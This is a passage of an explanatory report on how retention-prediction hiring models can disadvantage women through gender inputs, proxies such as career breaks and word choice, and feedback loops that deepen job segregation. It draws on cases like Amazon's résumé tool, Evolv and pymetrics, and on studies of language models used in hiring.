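In every row, the gender-aware model produces a larger disparity than perfect knowledge would, and the gain is at most 0.022 standard deviations. When d is 0.1, hiring the people who are truly most likely to stay would give a ratio above the American warning level of 0.80, but the gender-aware model's ratio is below that level even with a good signal.

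As ρ rises, meaning the evidence about applicants gets better, the two rankings become more alike. The gender-aware ratio improves, the ratio for the signal alone gets worse, and both approach the figure for perfect knowledge. An employer that knew its applicants very well would gain almost nothing from the gender field.

The disparity also grows as employers become more selective. In the main example, with d and ρ at 0.2, the gender-aware impact ratio would be 0.70 for an employer that hired half of all applicants, 0.45 for one that hired the top 10 percent, and about 0.30 for one that hired the top 1 percent. Small differences between averages have their largest effect at the extremes of a bell curve, so the most sought-after jobs would show the largest disparities.

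All of these figures assume that:

- equal numbers of women and men apply, and the employer hires strictly by rank;
- tendency to stay follows a bell curve with the same spread for both genders;
- the signal is equally reliable for both and doesn't systematically understate either;
- the model has the right figure for the gap.

The assumption that evidence is equally reliable for women and men is probably the weakest. Light and Ureta's findings suggest that an employer may have less reliable evidence about women, a possibility Phelps also considered. Fang and Moro explain that when two groups have the same average but one has noisier signals, the employer makes lower predictions for that group's high scorers, and higher predictions for its low scorers, than for people in the other group with the same scores.

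If the employer hires only the top-scoring applicants, the second effect cannot offset the first. Suppose women and men are equally likely to stay, but ρ is 0.2 for women and 0.3 for men. An employer using a gender-aware model that accounts for this difference in ρ would hire 7.7 percent of the women and 12.3 percent of the men, an impact ratio of 0.63.

Aigner and Cain described a hiring model of this kind, based on work by the psychologist R. L. Thorndike, and said it fits college admissions better than the labour market. An online vacancy with a hundred applicants is arguably closer to college admissions than to the jobs they had in mind. Fang and Moro report a stronger result from Cornell and Welch (1996). As the number of candidates per place grows, the probability that the better-measured group fills every place approaches one.

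Ignoring gender doesn't fully fix this problem. With those two reliabilities, an employer who ranked applicants by the raw signal would reverse the figures and hire 12.3 percent of the women, because their noisier signal produces more extreme scores. The employer would hire some of them because chance raised their questionnaire scores.

A real gender-blind model also differs from the "signal alone" rows because it has many inputs, and some may carry information about gender. The rows show what happens if the model has no such information.

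### Gender as an input in current research

Liu and Ge use gender, along with education, career length and past job changes, to predict which employees will move to another company. They reason that men and women change jobs in different patterns, that women often reduce their hours or suspend their careers for family reasons such as childbearing, and that people perceive women as having fewer chances of promotion. They acknowledge that the effect is diminishing but still consider gender an important feature.

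The childbearing argument for using gender fits Liu and Ge's data badly. They took 87,070 career profiles of people in IT-related sectors from a professional networking site in 2017, and they count turnover only when someone moves from one company to another. A woman who stops working after having a baby therefore doesn't count as a leaver. The argument would support using gender to predict career breaks, which their model doesn't predict.

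The profiles did not record gender either, so Liu and Ge used software to guess it from first names. A wrong guess would give someone the other gender's average, and the person would have no way of knowing.

Liu and Ge's results don't show whether gender made their model more accurate, because they removed all the employee factors at once and did not test removing gender by itself. Without those factors, the share of pairs the model ranked correctly fell from 70.4 to 60.7 percent. But the factors included the number of past job changes and the average time spent with previous employers, which are more obvious predictors of whether someone will move again. If gender behaves as it does in the worked example, removing it alone would have made very little difference to accuracy. An employer would need to run that test before it could claim that the field was worth having.

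Whether the score would disadvantage women or men depends on how a company uses it. If the model rated women as less likely to change jobs, recruiters using it to find candidates would approach fewer women. An employer screening applicants with the same score would favour women because it would expect them to stay.

Companies without data scientists can use automated model-building tools, which choose and tune a model. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, ran seven of these tools on a widely used set of employee records from IBM. The records include gender, and about 16 percent of the 1,470 employees leave.

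Narayanan compared the tools on several measures of fairness, including equalized odds. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter from Stanford's MS&E 125 course, defines equalized odds as equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates across groups. A model that flags likely leavers meets this standard if it catches the same share of the men and women who will leave, and wrongly flags the same share of the men and women who will stay. If the false-positive rates differ, a hiring model turns away a larger share of one gender's would-be stayers. In the main example, the gender-aware ranking hires about 20 percent of the men who would have stayed for a year, but only about 10 percent of the women who would have.

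| Tool | Equalized odds gap between men and women |
|---|---:|
| FLAML | 0.038 |
| AutoGluon | 0.045 |
| DataRobot | 0.046 |
| RapidMiner | 0.063 |
| PyCaret | 0.067 |
| H2O | 0.134 |
| Dataiku | 0.175 |

A gap of zero would mean equal error rates for men and women. The largest gap is more than four times the smallest, although every tool had the same data. Dataiku's model identified about six in ten of the women who left and five in ten of the men. Both Dataiku's model and H2O's wrongly flagged more men than women as likely to leave. An employer could therefore change which gender bears more of the errors by buying different software, without knowing it.

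These numbers come from invented records. tidymodels' *Job attrition*, the documentation for a copy of them, quotes IBM's description of a "fictional data set" created by its data scientists. The records are therefore not evidence of how long real women or men stay in a job. Only about 235 of the fictional employees leave, so a handful of them can change a tool's score by several percentage points.

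The small gaps may also make some of the tools look fairer than they are. AutoGluon, FLAML and PyCaret identified almost every employee who left, while DataRobot identified a little over half and RapidMiner between 33 and 39 percent. Narayanan warns that some tools may have overfitted, which means memorising the training records instead of finding patterns that hold for new people. A model that has memorised who left will make few errors about either gender in those records, so a small gap there doesn't show that it will be fair to applicants.

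Narayanan compared one tool with another, not the same tool with and without the gender column, so the comparison can't show whether using gender as an input caused the differences. A tool can make unequal errors without using gender.

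## How a model infers gender from other information

Deleting the gender field removes the direct record of an applicant's gender from a retention model's data, but the other fields still contain information about it. If women left sooner than men in the employer's records, any feature that is more common among women will help to predict leaving, even if it has no effect on whether anyone stays. The model then gives lower scores to applicants with that feature, including men.

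### How a career break acquires a penalty

Suppose an employer has records of equal numbers of men and women. Sixty percent of the men and 54 percent of the women stayed for a year. Ten percent of the men and 30 percent of the women had taken a career break before joining. Within each gender, people who had taken a break stayed at the same rate as those who hadn't.

A gender-aware model trained on these records would give the break no weight. A gender-blind model can't separate the effect of the break from that of gender. Women make up 75 percent of people with a break (30 of every 40) but about 44 percent of people without one (70 of every 160). As a result, 55.5 percent of people with a break stayed, compared with 57.4 percent of people without one, and the model lowers its predicted retention rate for anyone with a break by about 1.9 points.

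| Applicant | True chance of staying | Gender-blind prediction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Man without a break | 60.0% | 57.4% |
| Man with a break | 60.0% | 55.5% |
| Woman without a break | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Woman with a break | 54.0% | 55.5% |

If the employer rejects everyone with a prediction below 56 percent, it rejects 30 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men. The impact ratio is 0.78, just under the American warning level of 0.8. The employer also rejects men with a break, who are more likely to stay than the women it accepts.

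Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. For a feature that an applicant either has or lacks, the weight in the gender-blind model is

β + γδ

Here β is the feature's effect on staying among people of the same gender, and γ is women's chance of staying minus men's when the feature is the same. δ is the share of women among people with the feature minus their share among people without it. In the example, the weight is 0 + (−6) × (0.75 − 0.4375), or −1.875 points. For a numerical feature, such as months out of work, δ is the slope from a regression of gender on the feature.

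The penalty therefore depends on the past employees in the records. If only a tenth of them had been women, the same break rates would have produced a penalty of about 1.0 point. If women had stayed longer than men, as Light and Ureta found for people born in the early 1950s, γ would be positive and the break would raise the prediction instead of lowering it.

In this example, deleting the gender field still reduces the gap between men's and women's average scores from 6 points to about 0.4. When the other features are related to staying only through gender, the fraction of the gap that remains equals the fraction of the variation in gender that those features explain, which is about 6 percent here.

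But applications contain many features. Suppose three more follow the same pattern as the career break, and all four are unrelated to one another among people of the same gender. About 99 percent of applicants with all four features would be women, and an accurate gender-blind model would score these applicants 4.3 points below those with none. The gap in average scores between women and men would rise to 1.3 points.

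### Proxies and relevant features

The career break in the example has no effect of its own (β = 0) and predicts leaving only because it is linked to gender. Many real features would both affect retention themselves and act as proxies for gender. If a break did reduce the chance of staying by 2 points, the gender-blind model would deduct about 3.9 points, and only a little over half of that would reflect the break itself.

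A feature can also be relevant in itself and still exclude more women than men. Suppose people who can't work nights tend to leave a night-shift job, and more women than men can't work nights. If men and women with the same availability stay equally often, γ is zero and the model gives availability the right weight. Fewer women than men will pass, but the model isn't using availability to infer gender.

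*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it does so. An employer can do this without intending to or knowing that the practice is linked to the group. A rule requiring night-shift availability would not count, because it would be just as useful if men and women had the same availability.

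What an employer can do about proxies for gender depends on why gender predicts leaving. In what Prince and Schwarcz call indirect proxy discrimination, gender stands in for a measurable cause that is missing from the data. If women leave sooner only because the employer pays them less, adding pay to the model would make gender and its proxies uninformative. If women leave because of harassment that nobody recorded, the employer has no data on the cause to add. Prince and Schwarcz call this case opaque, and use "causal" only when a protected trait directly affects the outcome.

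They argue that proxy discrimination is virtually inevitable in the causal and opaque cases, because software uses less obvious proxies when the obvious ones are deleted, and more data makes it better at finding them. This is convincing for very large datasets, but too strong for many employers. With 8,119 records, the total from the three Mexican firms, the estimated penalty for a career break in the example would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance could easily wipe out the 1.9-point penalty or double it.

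### Work history

If the reason for a career break continues, the break could help predict whether an applicant will stay. For example, the applicant may still care for a relative who could suddenly need more help. A break that ended years ago is much weaker evidence. Among the women born in the 1950s whom Light and Ureta studied, a birth raised the risk of leaving for only about a year.

Evolv, an American company that analysed the records of hourly workers, found that people who had been unemployed for a long time stayed in their new jobs as long as other hires did, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Big Data Will Mean the End to Job Interviews*. Unemployment differs from time off to raise children, but the finding is a reason to doubt that people with gaps in their CVs leave sooner.

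Taking leave can also count against men. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives the example of a promotion algorithm that ignores sex but penalises employees who take more paternity leave.

Part-time work is more common among women, and what it predicts about retention depends on the vacancy. Someone who wants short hours may soon leave a full-time job but stay for years in a part-time one. The employer can ask applicants what hours they want. Once the model has that answer, a history of part-time work may add little except information about gender.

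The number and length of past jobs are more plausibly relevant, because they record the behaviour that the model is meant to predict, but the evidence is mixed. Light and Ureta found that work history helped to predict which of the younger women would leave. But in an analysis of 100,000 call-centre workers, described in Xray Delta's *You're Hired*, people who had often changed jobs were no more likely to quit.

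Where past tenure does predict staying, it probably reflects a mixture of reasons for leaving earlier jobs. Women in Light and Ureta's surveys gave health or family reasons for leaving much more often than men did, so a short job on a woman's CV may reflect a birth ten years ago, and one on a man's may reflect a better offer. A gender-blind model has to treat the two jobs alike unless another feature distinguishes them.

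### Commuting distance and Evolv

A long commute takes time and money every day, so it could plausibly make people quit whatever their gender. Reason's *Moneyball in the Workplace* suggests that staff with a commute of 10 minutes or less may be a fifth more likely to stay six months than staff who travel for 45 minutes or longer. Human recruiters also seem to consider distance. In a field experiment reported in *Neighborhood Affluence or Long Commutes*, applicants with distant addresses received 14 percent fewer callbacks than applicants from nearby neighbourhoods of similar affluence.

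The effect of commuting distance on women's scores depends on where they apply. If caring for children leads more women to look for work close to home, a model that scores short commutes higher would favour them.

Evolv faced this problem with race. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), Barocas and Selbst told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that Evolv had found distance from work to be one of the best predictors of turnover. The company knew that distance could be closely linked to race because American neighbourhoods are segregated, so it excluded distance. They added that other companies kept using it.

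Xerox used Evolv's software to screen call-centre applicants, and expected to replace about 20,000 of its 54,000 customer service agents in one year. Accounts from the time don't fully agree on how this screening treated commuting distance. MIT Technology Review's *The Machine-Readable Workforce* (2013) described a short commute as "a must". The accounts may differ because Evolv reported distance to some clients separately from the applicant's score.

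Evolv itself argued in a July 2013 report, under the heading "The Commuting Myth", that having lunch spots, dry cleaners and daycare near the office mattered far more to employees than how far they commuted.

*From What Distance Is Discrimination*, a blog post from the same year, objected that such correlations give no information about any particular applicant, so employers would pass over qualified people solely because of where they live. This is true of distance and every other feature in a retention model.

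Evolv faced a harder problem because distance seemed both relevant to employee retention and linked to race. Dropping it made the model somewhat less accurate and may not have removed all the information it carried. Smithsonian Magazine's summary of Evolv's findings also lists reliable transportation as a trait of dependable call-centre staff, which could be related to where people live.

### Names, colleges and Amazon's résumé tool

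First names are close to a pure proxy for gender. A name usually reveals gender, but it can't plausibly make someone leave a job, except by affecting how colleagues treat them. Liu and Ge used software to guess gender from the names on career profiles.

Women's colleges and clubs are unusual proxies because they identify a few women almost with certainty but provide little information about everyone else. Fagan calls such features asymmetric substitutes. Suppose 2 percent of women and no men have the word "women's" on their CV, and the word itself has no bearing on whether they stay. With the same 6-point gap as before, a gender-blind model would lower those women's scores by about 3 points, more than the penalty for a career break.

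Amazon came across this kind of proxy while building a hiring tool. A team had been working since 2014 on software that gave applicants one to five stars (Dastin, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, 2018). The models learned from ten years of CVs sent to Amazon, most of them from men (Recruiter, *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*, 2018). By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

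Dastin's article, as quoted by the blog Superpunch (2018), reports that Amazon's hiring tool penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges. It also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms neutrally, but people familiar with the project said the software could still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways.

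Gender information is especially hard to remove from an applicant's wording because any word can carry a little of it. A verb might also reflect the kind of work someone did, so it may not be purely a proxy for gender, but there is no obvious reason why writing "executed" would make an engineer stay longer.

Amazon eventually abandoned the project. Arab News (2018), which carried the same story, reported that the tool was returning results almost at random, so gender bias was not its only fault. The case is only indirect evidence about retention models, because the tool rated applicants by patterns in past CVs and did not forecast how long they would stay.

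### Testing for proxies

One way to test whether the retention model's features reveal gender is to train a second model to predict gender from them. Given a random woman and a random man, the second model should pick out the woman 50 percent of the time if the features contain no information about gender. The career break alone would raise this to 60 percent, and the four similar features to 75 percent. The Mexican platform could run this test on its 42 questions, because it records applicants' gender even though its models don't use it.

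This test can miss proxies that affect few people. The word "women's" in the example above would raise the figure only to 51 percent, although it reveals the gender of everyone who uses it. The test also measures only whether information about gender is available. If men and women in the records stayed equally long, that information would not help the retention model predict how long someone stays.

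A second test measures how much of a feature's predictive value remains once gender is known. The analyst trains the retention model twice, first without gender and then with it, and compares the weight on the feature. In the original example, the career-break penalty falls from 1.9 points to zero, so the break is only a proxy for gender. If the break also had a real effect of 2 points, the penalty would fall from 3.9 to 2.0.

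For random forests and similar models, which have no single weight to compare, the analyst can shuffle the career-break values among applicants and measure how much accuracy falls, once with gender in the model and once without it.

Neither version proves that a feature that still predicts leaving is relevant in itself. A career break, for example, might still predict leaving because it is related to age or health. Both versions also need gender data, and enough of it to distinguish a small proxy effect from chance.

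Features can also act as a proxy when combined. A graduation year and a job start date may each reveal little, but together they show a gap between graduating and starting the job. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) therefore breaks the model into intermediate calculations and provides algorithms for detecting those that stand in for protected information.

Fagan proposes a single measure for a whole model, which he calls its proxy power. In his simplest example, a bank predicts loan defaults from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. When an analyst adds marital status to the model, both features lose all their predictive value, so they were only proxies for divorce. For less clear cases, he suggests multiplying each feature's correlation with the protected trait by its importance to the prediction, then adding the results. He acknowledges this can be inaccurate.

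Fagan also offers a shortcut: add the protected trait to the model and see how much more of the variation in the outcome the model explains. A smaller increase is supposed to mean less proxy power. In the career-break example, adding gender explains another 0.37 percent of the variation in staying for a model with no information about gender, 0.34 percent for the career-break model, and nothing for a model with a perfect proxy, because the proxy already contains all the information gender would add. The shortcut would therefore rank the worst model as the best. The measure is clearly unsuitable for pure proxies, though Fagan does warn that its suitability depends on the context.

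His basic rule, which doesn't depend on the shortcut, is that if two models predict equally well, the employer should use the one with less proxy power. In his example, a hiring algorithm that includes applicants' college majors recommends 60 men and 40 women. Without majors, it recommends 50 of each, and the projected profit is the same. Employers may often face similar choices with retention models, because gender adds little accuracy when the true gap is small.

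Barocas and Selbst told the commission that there is no obvious way to decide how closely a relevant feature must correlate with a protected group to be a problem. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* goes further in the case of race, arguing that what counts as a proxy is a moral and political choice that statistics can't settle.

### Tests of language models

Employers can now use a general-purpose language model to read a CV and recommend whether to hire the person. The model processes names, colleges, dates and wording together. But its associations come from the text it was trained on and later training, not from one employer's turnover records, so it may not disadvantage the gender whose members left that employer sooner.

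Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 American occupations. All the instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow human norms and preferences, favoured women. These models chose women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men, an effect about as large as that of an extra year of education. The advantage was larger in better-paid occupations.

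Instruction tuning seems to cause most of the advantage for women. Wang and colleagues compared ten instruction-tuned models with the same models without it, and found that tuning increased the advantage roughly fivefold. Past experiments with human employers found an advantage for women of only about 4 percent.

The profiles stated each candidate's gender, so the study doesn't show how well models infer it. It is still relevant to CVs with little detail, because the extra training introduced a penalty of about 6 percent for women when a profile gave no work experience. This offset part of their advantage. It is the closest the study comes to testing career breaks, but missing information about work experience is not the same as a gap in employment.

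In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) tested inference more directly by using names to signal gender and race. They gave three small open models 111 CVs for an IT job and asked for a yes-or-no hiring decision. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups.

Researchers wrote some sentences in the voice of an expert and others in the voice of a beginner, compared a model's internal activity on the two sets, and found a pattern that represented expertise. Strengthening that pattern in one model raised its hiring rate from 49.6 to 74.6 percent, and weakening it lowered the rate to 24.8 percent. The strength of such patterns differed between groups defined by race and gender, even though the hiring decisions did not differ significantly.

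This is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it may seem. One of the three models recommended hiring 95 percent of candidates, which left little room for a gap to appear, and all three are older and much smaller than the leading models of 2026. The internal differences also don't show that women would lose jobs, because the direction and size of any effect could change with the question.

Neither study reported testing predictions of how long a candidate would stay, or the effect of career breaks or parental leave. A model that favours women when asked whom to hire could still predict that a mother returning from leave will quit. Researchers could test this by giving a model CVs that differ only in the name, whether there is a one-year gap, and whether parental leave is given as the reason, then asking for the probability that each person will still be in the job after twelve months.

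## How retention predictions increase job segregation

Job segregation is the concentration of men and women in different occupations (horizontal segregation) or at different ranks (vertical segregation). A retention model can add to both, because the employer builds the next model from the records of the people this one selects. Fabris and colleagues describe this feedback loop in hiring software generally. Decisions about existing staff, such as dismissals, also affect later models, because they change how long people stay.

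### The feedback loop

In a workplace where women have left slightly sooner than men, the loop would run as follows:

1. The model gives women lower scores, so the employer hires fewer of them.
2. The women who do get jobs have fewer female colleagues.
3. Being outnumbered makes some of them more likely to quit.
4. Their departures enter the personnel records, where the retention gap widens.
5. The employer retrains the model on the new records, and it selects fewer women than before.

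The same could happen to men in a nursery or care home. In either case, the loop depends on whether outnumbered workers leave sooner, and how much sooner.

The earlier example, in which an employer hires the top 10 percent of applicants, can show how strong this effect would have to be. Equal numbers of women and men apply, and signal reliability (ρ) is 0.2. When the retention gap d is small, women's share of hires is about 0.5 − 0.98d with a gender-aware model and about 0.5 − 0.20d with a gender-blind model that has no proxies for gender.

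Now suppose the employer replaces all its staff in each round, and that the gap grows as women become scarcer, so that d = 1.5 × (0.5 − women's share of staff). Women start with 45 percent of the jobs. The 1.5 is an assumption, chosen to show what a runaway loop would look like.

| Round of hiring | Women's share, gender-aware model | Women's share, gender-blind model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start | 45.0% | 45.0% |
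| 1 | 42.7% | 48.5% |
| 2 | 39.2% | 49.6% |
| 3 | 34.1% | 49.9% |

Women start 5 percentage points short of half, which produces a d of 0.075. The gender-aware model increases the shortfall to 7.4 points, and each later round multiplies it by 1.47 (0.98 × 1.5). With the gender-blind model, the multiplier is about 0.3, so the shortfall shrinks each round. A gender-blind model with strong proxies would have a multiplier between these two.

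The shortfall grows only if the multiplier is above 1. For the gender-aware model, this requires the figure assumed to be 1.5 to be above about 1.02. For the gender-blind model, that figure would have to exceed 5.

Few employers replace everyone at once. If an employer replaced only a fifth of its staff in each round, women's share under the gender-aware model would be 43.5 percent after three rounds, but still falling.

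### Whether outnumbered workers leave sooner

The largest study suggests that the real effect is much weaker than 1.5. *Birds, Birds, Birds* (Hirsch, Jahn and Zwick, 2019) followed 3.4 million jobs at 1,780 large West German factories between 1975 and 2016. It compared people within the same workplace as its staff changed, which removes lasting differences between employers. When the share of colleagues of their own sex was 10 percentage points higher, workers moved to other employers at a rate about 1.8 percent lower.

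In a workplace that is 45 percent female, the share of same-sex colleagues is 10 percentage points lower for women than for men. The German estimate therefore implies that women's exit rate would rise by just under 2 percent relative to men's. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, this is a d between 0.01 and 0.02, compared with 0.075 in the illustration. The assumed strength of 1.5 should therefore be about 0.2 or 0.3, at which even a gender-aware model would bring women's share back towards half.

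A weak feedback loop can still enlarge a gap that has another cause. If low pay or inflexible hours made women leave sooner even in a balanced workplace, with a d of 0.1, a gender-aware model would hire about 40 percent women. If being outnumbered then added to the gap at a strength of 0.3, women's share would keep falling for a few rounds and settle near 36 percent.

Other studies disagree about whether women are more likely to leave when men outnumber them. *Location matters* (Elvira and Cohen, 2001) found that women were less likely to leave when more women worked at their job level. But *Workforce dissimilarity and job changes* (Ilmakunnas, 2025), which used Finnish employment registers, found that women were less likely to change jobs when more of their colleagues were men. It also found that men were more likely to change jobs when more of their colleagues were women.

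These results may be compatible. Hirsch and colleagues could not estimate the effect separately for men and women, so men's behaviour may account for much of their result. A model's predictions also depend on the difference between men's and women's exit rates. If an employer hires fewer women, and the remaining women become slightly less likely to leave while the men become much less likely to leave, the gap will still widen.

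The effect may also reverse when there are very few women. *The Effects of Gender Composition in Academic Departments on Faculty Turnover* (1995) covered 50 university departments from 1977 to 1988. Turnover among women rose with their share of a department until that share reached about 35 to 40 percent, then began to fall. In a department already below that level, hiring fewer women might therefore slow the loop.

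Occupational status matters too. *Attrition from male-dominated occupations*, which used American survey data, found that a larger share of men made women more likely to leave low-status occupations. Women in high-status occupations were less likely to leave if the occupation was strongly male-dominated. This suggests that the loop is a greater danger in low-status work, such as warehouse jobs, than in high-status work, such as surgery.

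The evidence more consistently suggests that men leave female-dominated jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics summarises research by Torre, which found that men who take such jobs leave faster than women and faster than the men already there, though more of them stay in managerial and professional jobs. Some may leave for better pay and promotion elsewhere, or because of stereotypes about men who do the work.

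The sociologist Per Block compared hypothetical occupations that differed only in the share of women among new entrants. Her.ie (2023) reports that men were twice as likely to leave when that share was 75 percent as when it was 25 percent. This finding is about leaving an occupation, and a man can leave an employer without leaving his occupation.

### Rejected applicants leave no record

Segregation can also grow even if nobody quits because they are outnumbered. If a model overestimates how long people from a group will stay, the employer hires them, some leave early, and the new records correct the mistake. If the model underestimates how long they will stay, the mistake persists because the employer rejects them and never sees how long they would have stayed.

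Suppose 1,000 employers each have records of 20 women and 200 men, and every worker has a 60 percent chance of staying for a year. Each employer hires from a group only if at least half of that group in its records stayed for a year. By chance, about 128 employers will rule out women, and only one or two will rule out men.

Those 128 employers stop hiring women, so their later records can't correct their underestimate of women's retention. About as many employers overestimate women's retention by a similar amount, but they keep hiring women and soon learn the true rate. The lasting errors are therefore the ones that exclude people, and they mostly affect whichever gender was already scarce in the records, because small samples vary more. If the records covered 20 men and 200 women, the employers would exclude men.

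Retention models use more than gender, so few would reject every woman. But a model can still reject everyone in a narrower group, such as women with a career break or people whose answers resemble those of a few past leavers. An employer can learn whether such applicants would stay by hiring some of them despite their low scores.

Applicants may also react to hiring decisions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) classifies the ways automated decisions change the data used for later decisions. In one, the sampling feedback loop, decisions affect who turns up to be assessed, and a whole group may disappear from the candidate pool. If women hear that a warehouse rarely hires women and stop applying, the employer will have few women to choose from even if it improves the model.

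### When many employers use the same rule

A rule that favours whichever gender has stayed longer in a given job can separate women from men without disadvantaging women overall. Suppose 10,000 people apply for warehouse jobs, 30 percent of them women, and 10,000 apply for care jobs, 70 percent of them women. In each field, the majority gender stays slightly longer, with a d of 0.06, about what the German estimate would imply.

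If employers in both fields use gender-aware models to hire the top 10 percent of applicants, women get about 25 percent of the warehouse jobs and 75 percent of the care jobs. The impact ratio is about 0.79 in each field, disadvantaging women in warehouse work and men in care work. Across both fields combined, women and men have the same chance of being hired.

A vendor that checked only its combined results would therefore miss the problem. Something similar happened with race at the assessment company pymetrics. Its researchers pooled all applications and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* later analysed the company's records separately for each position and did find adverse impact.

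Current staff also directly influence who is hired next through pymetrics' models. Pymetrics trains each model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in pymetrics' database. If most of those employees are men, most of the model's examples of a good match are men.

Sharing a vendor can also make repeated rejection more likely. Forty-two of the pymetrics models screened applicants for more than one company, so rejection by one company meant rejection by the others that used the same model. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected by chance. These results cover all applicants, so they don't show that women were more likely than men to be rejected for every position.

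Segregation can increase before anyone applies. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reviews evidence that advertising platforms can reproduce the gender balance of occupations whatever audience the advertiser chooses. In one study it cites, women were less likely to be shown advertisements for science and technology careers, even though the targeting was gender-neutral.

A classifier can reduce a minority's share of the people it selects. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov et al., 2019) used 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations to train models to predict each person's occupation. Women were 14.6 percent of the surgeons. One model correctly identified 71 percent of the male surgeons but only 54.5 percent of the female ones, so women were 11.6 percent of the surgeons it recognised. A recruiter who used the model to find surgeons would start with a list more male than the profession.

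De-Arteaga and colleagues call this "compounding imbalance" and prove when it occurs. If a group makes up less than half of an occupation, and the model recognises a smaller share of its members, the group's share of the people recognised must be lower than its share of the occupation. The ratio of women to men changes as follows:

(women ÷ men) among those recognised = (women ÷ men) in the occupation × (women's recognition rate ÷ men's recognition rate)

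The pattern held across occupations and applied to men too, who were recognised less often in fields where they were scarce. Deleting names and pronouns reduced the differences but didn't remove them. The correlation between women's share of an occupation and their advantage in being recognised fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

For a retention model, the equivalent of the recognition rate is the share of would-be stayers who get hired. In the earlier example with a d of 0.2, this rate under the gender-aware ranking was about 20 percent for men and 10 percent for women. If women were 30 percent of the would-be stayers in a field, they would be only 18 percent of the stayers hired at those rates.

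De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated ten rounds in which only the people recognised in one round could enter the next, and the minority kept shrinking. The simulation is harsher than a real labour market, where new people enter every year and someone rejected by one employer can apply to another.

Human recruiters already favour whichever gender is common in an occupation. *Gender composition predicts gender bias* (Galos and Coppock, 2023) reanalysed 57 of the more than 70 experiments in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications and varied the applicant's gender. Its estimates imply that being a woman lowers the chance of a callback or similar response by 3.0 percentage points in an occupation with no women and raises it by 5.1 points in an all-female one. The estimated effect is zero when women hold about 37 percent of the jobs.

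Galos and Coppock don't claim that an occupation's gender mix causes the bias, because the same forces may have produced both. The two biases don't cancel out in pay, since male-dominated occupations tend to pay more. The finding means that the employer records used to train a retention model may already reflect recruiters' preference for the usual gender. The model could add to that preference or replace it with a weaker one.

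### Training and promotion

Retention predictions can also keep women in lower ranks after they are hired. Promoting someone often involves an upfront cost, such as training, which the employer recovers only if the person stays. Suppose the cost is $10,000, and the employer estimates that a man has an 80 percent chance of staying long enough to repay it and a woman has a 70 percent chance. To justify the cost, the man would have to bring in at least $12,500 if he stayed, and the woman about $14,300 if she stayed. The employer would therefore promote a man who would bring in $13,000 and pass over a woman who would bring in $14,000.

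Lazear and Rosen (1990) proposed a similar theory in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Job Ladders* to explain why men earned more than women overall but the same within narrow job categories. In their model, both sexes have the same range of ability, but employers set a higher standard for promoting women because they expect women to have better alternatives to paid work. Abler women therefore lose promotions to less able men, and the pay gap arises because men hold more of the higher-paying jobs.

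Like withheld training, the higher standard can itself give women a reason to leave, and this may include women who were not passed over. *Working for Female Managers* (2010), a study of mergers and acquisitions, found that when the number of female top managers in an occupation increased, women in that occupation became less likely to quit and men became more likely to.

Employers' expectations can even create a difference between two groups that began the same. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) modelled workers who decide whether to learn the skills for a better job, and employers who then decide whom to place in that job after seeing an imperfect test result. Employers who doubt a group set it a higher standard, which can make learning the skills less worthwhile for its members. Fewer of them then learn the skills, which makes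 the employers' doubt correct.

An invented example shows how both beliefs can fit the facts. A promotion is worth 0.8 to every worker, and the cost of learning the skills is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both men and women. The test clearly passes 25 percent of skilled workers, clearly fails 75 percent of unskilled workers, and gives everyone else an unclear result. The employer gains from promoting people with unclear results only if more than half of them are skilled.

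| | Men | Women |
|---|---:|---:|
| Employer promotes people with unclear results | Yes | No |
| Chance of promotion with the skills | 100% | 25% |
| Chance of promotion without the skills | 25% | 0% |
| Value of learning the skills | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Share who learn them | 60% | 20% |
| Share skilled among those with unclear results | 82% | 43% |

The employer is right to promote men with unclear results and refuse women with the same results, but only because its own policy discouraged women from learning. It promotes 70 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women. A model trained on these records would correctly identify gender as a predictor of skill.

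Coate and Loury write the condition for a self-confirming belief as π = G(β(s(π))), where π is the share of a group that employers believe to be qualified and s(π) is the standard they set based on that belief. β is the benefit of qualifying under that standard, and G is the share of workers whose cost of qualifying is no higher than the benefit. If more than one value of π satisfies the equation, identical groups can end up at different values, with both employers and workers worse off at the lower one.

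No single employer in the model can end the pattern, because workers choose their skills before they know who will employ them. This matters less for retention, since much of what keeps people in a job develops after they start. Coate and Loury note that an employer that understood the problem could try different promotion standards and see whether its staff responded.

In the model, requiring employers to promote both groups at the same rate can end the false belief, but it can also lead employers to lower the standard for the group they doubt, so its members still have little reason to learn.

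### What could stop the loop

Competition should help people whom a model wrongly rejects, because another employer can hire them, especially when employers use different models. In the pymetrics data, every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one of the company's models if they had applied to every position. But when warehouses reject women and care homes hire them, the labour market becomes more segregated even though the women have jobs.

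The mistake also puts the employer at little competitive disadvantage. In the earlier example, wrongly believing in a gap of 0.2 barely lowered retention, so a rival that avoided the error would gain very little.

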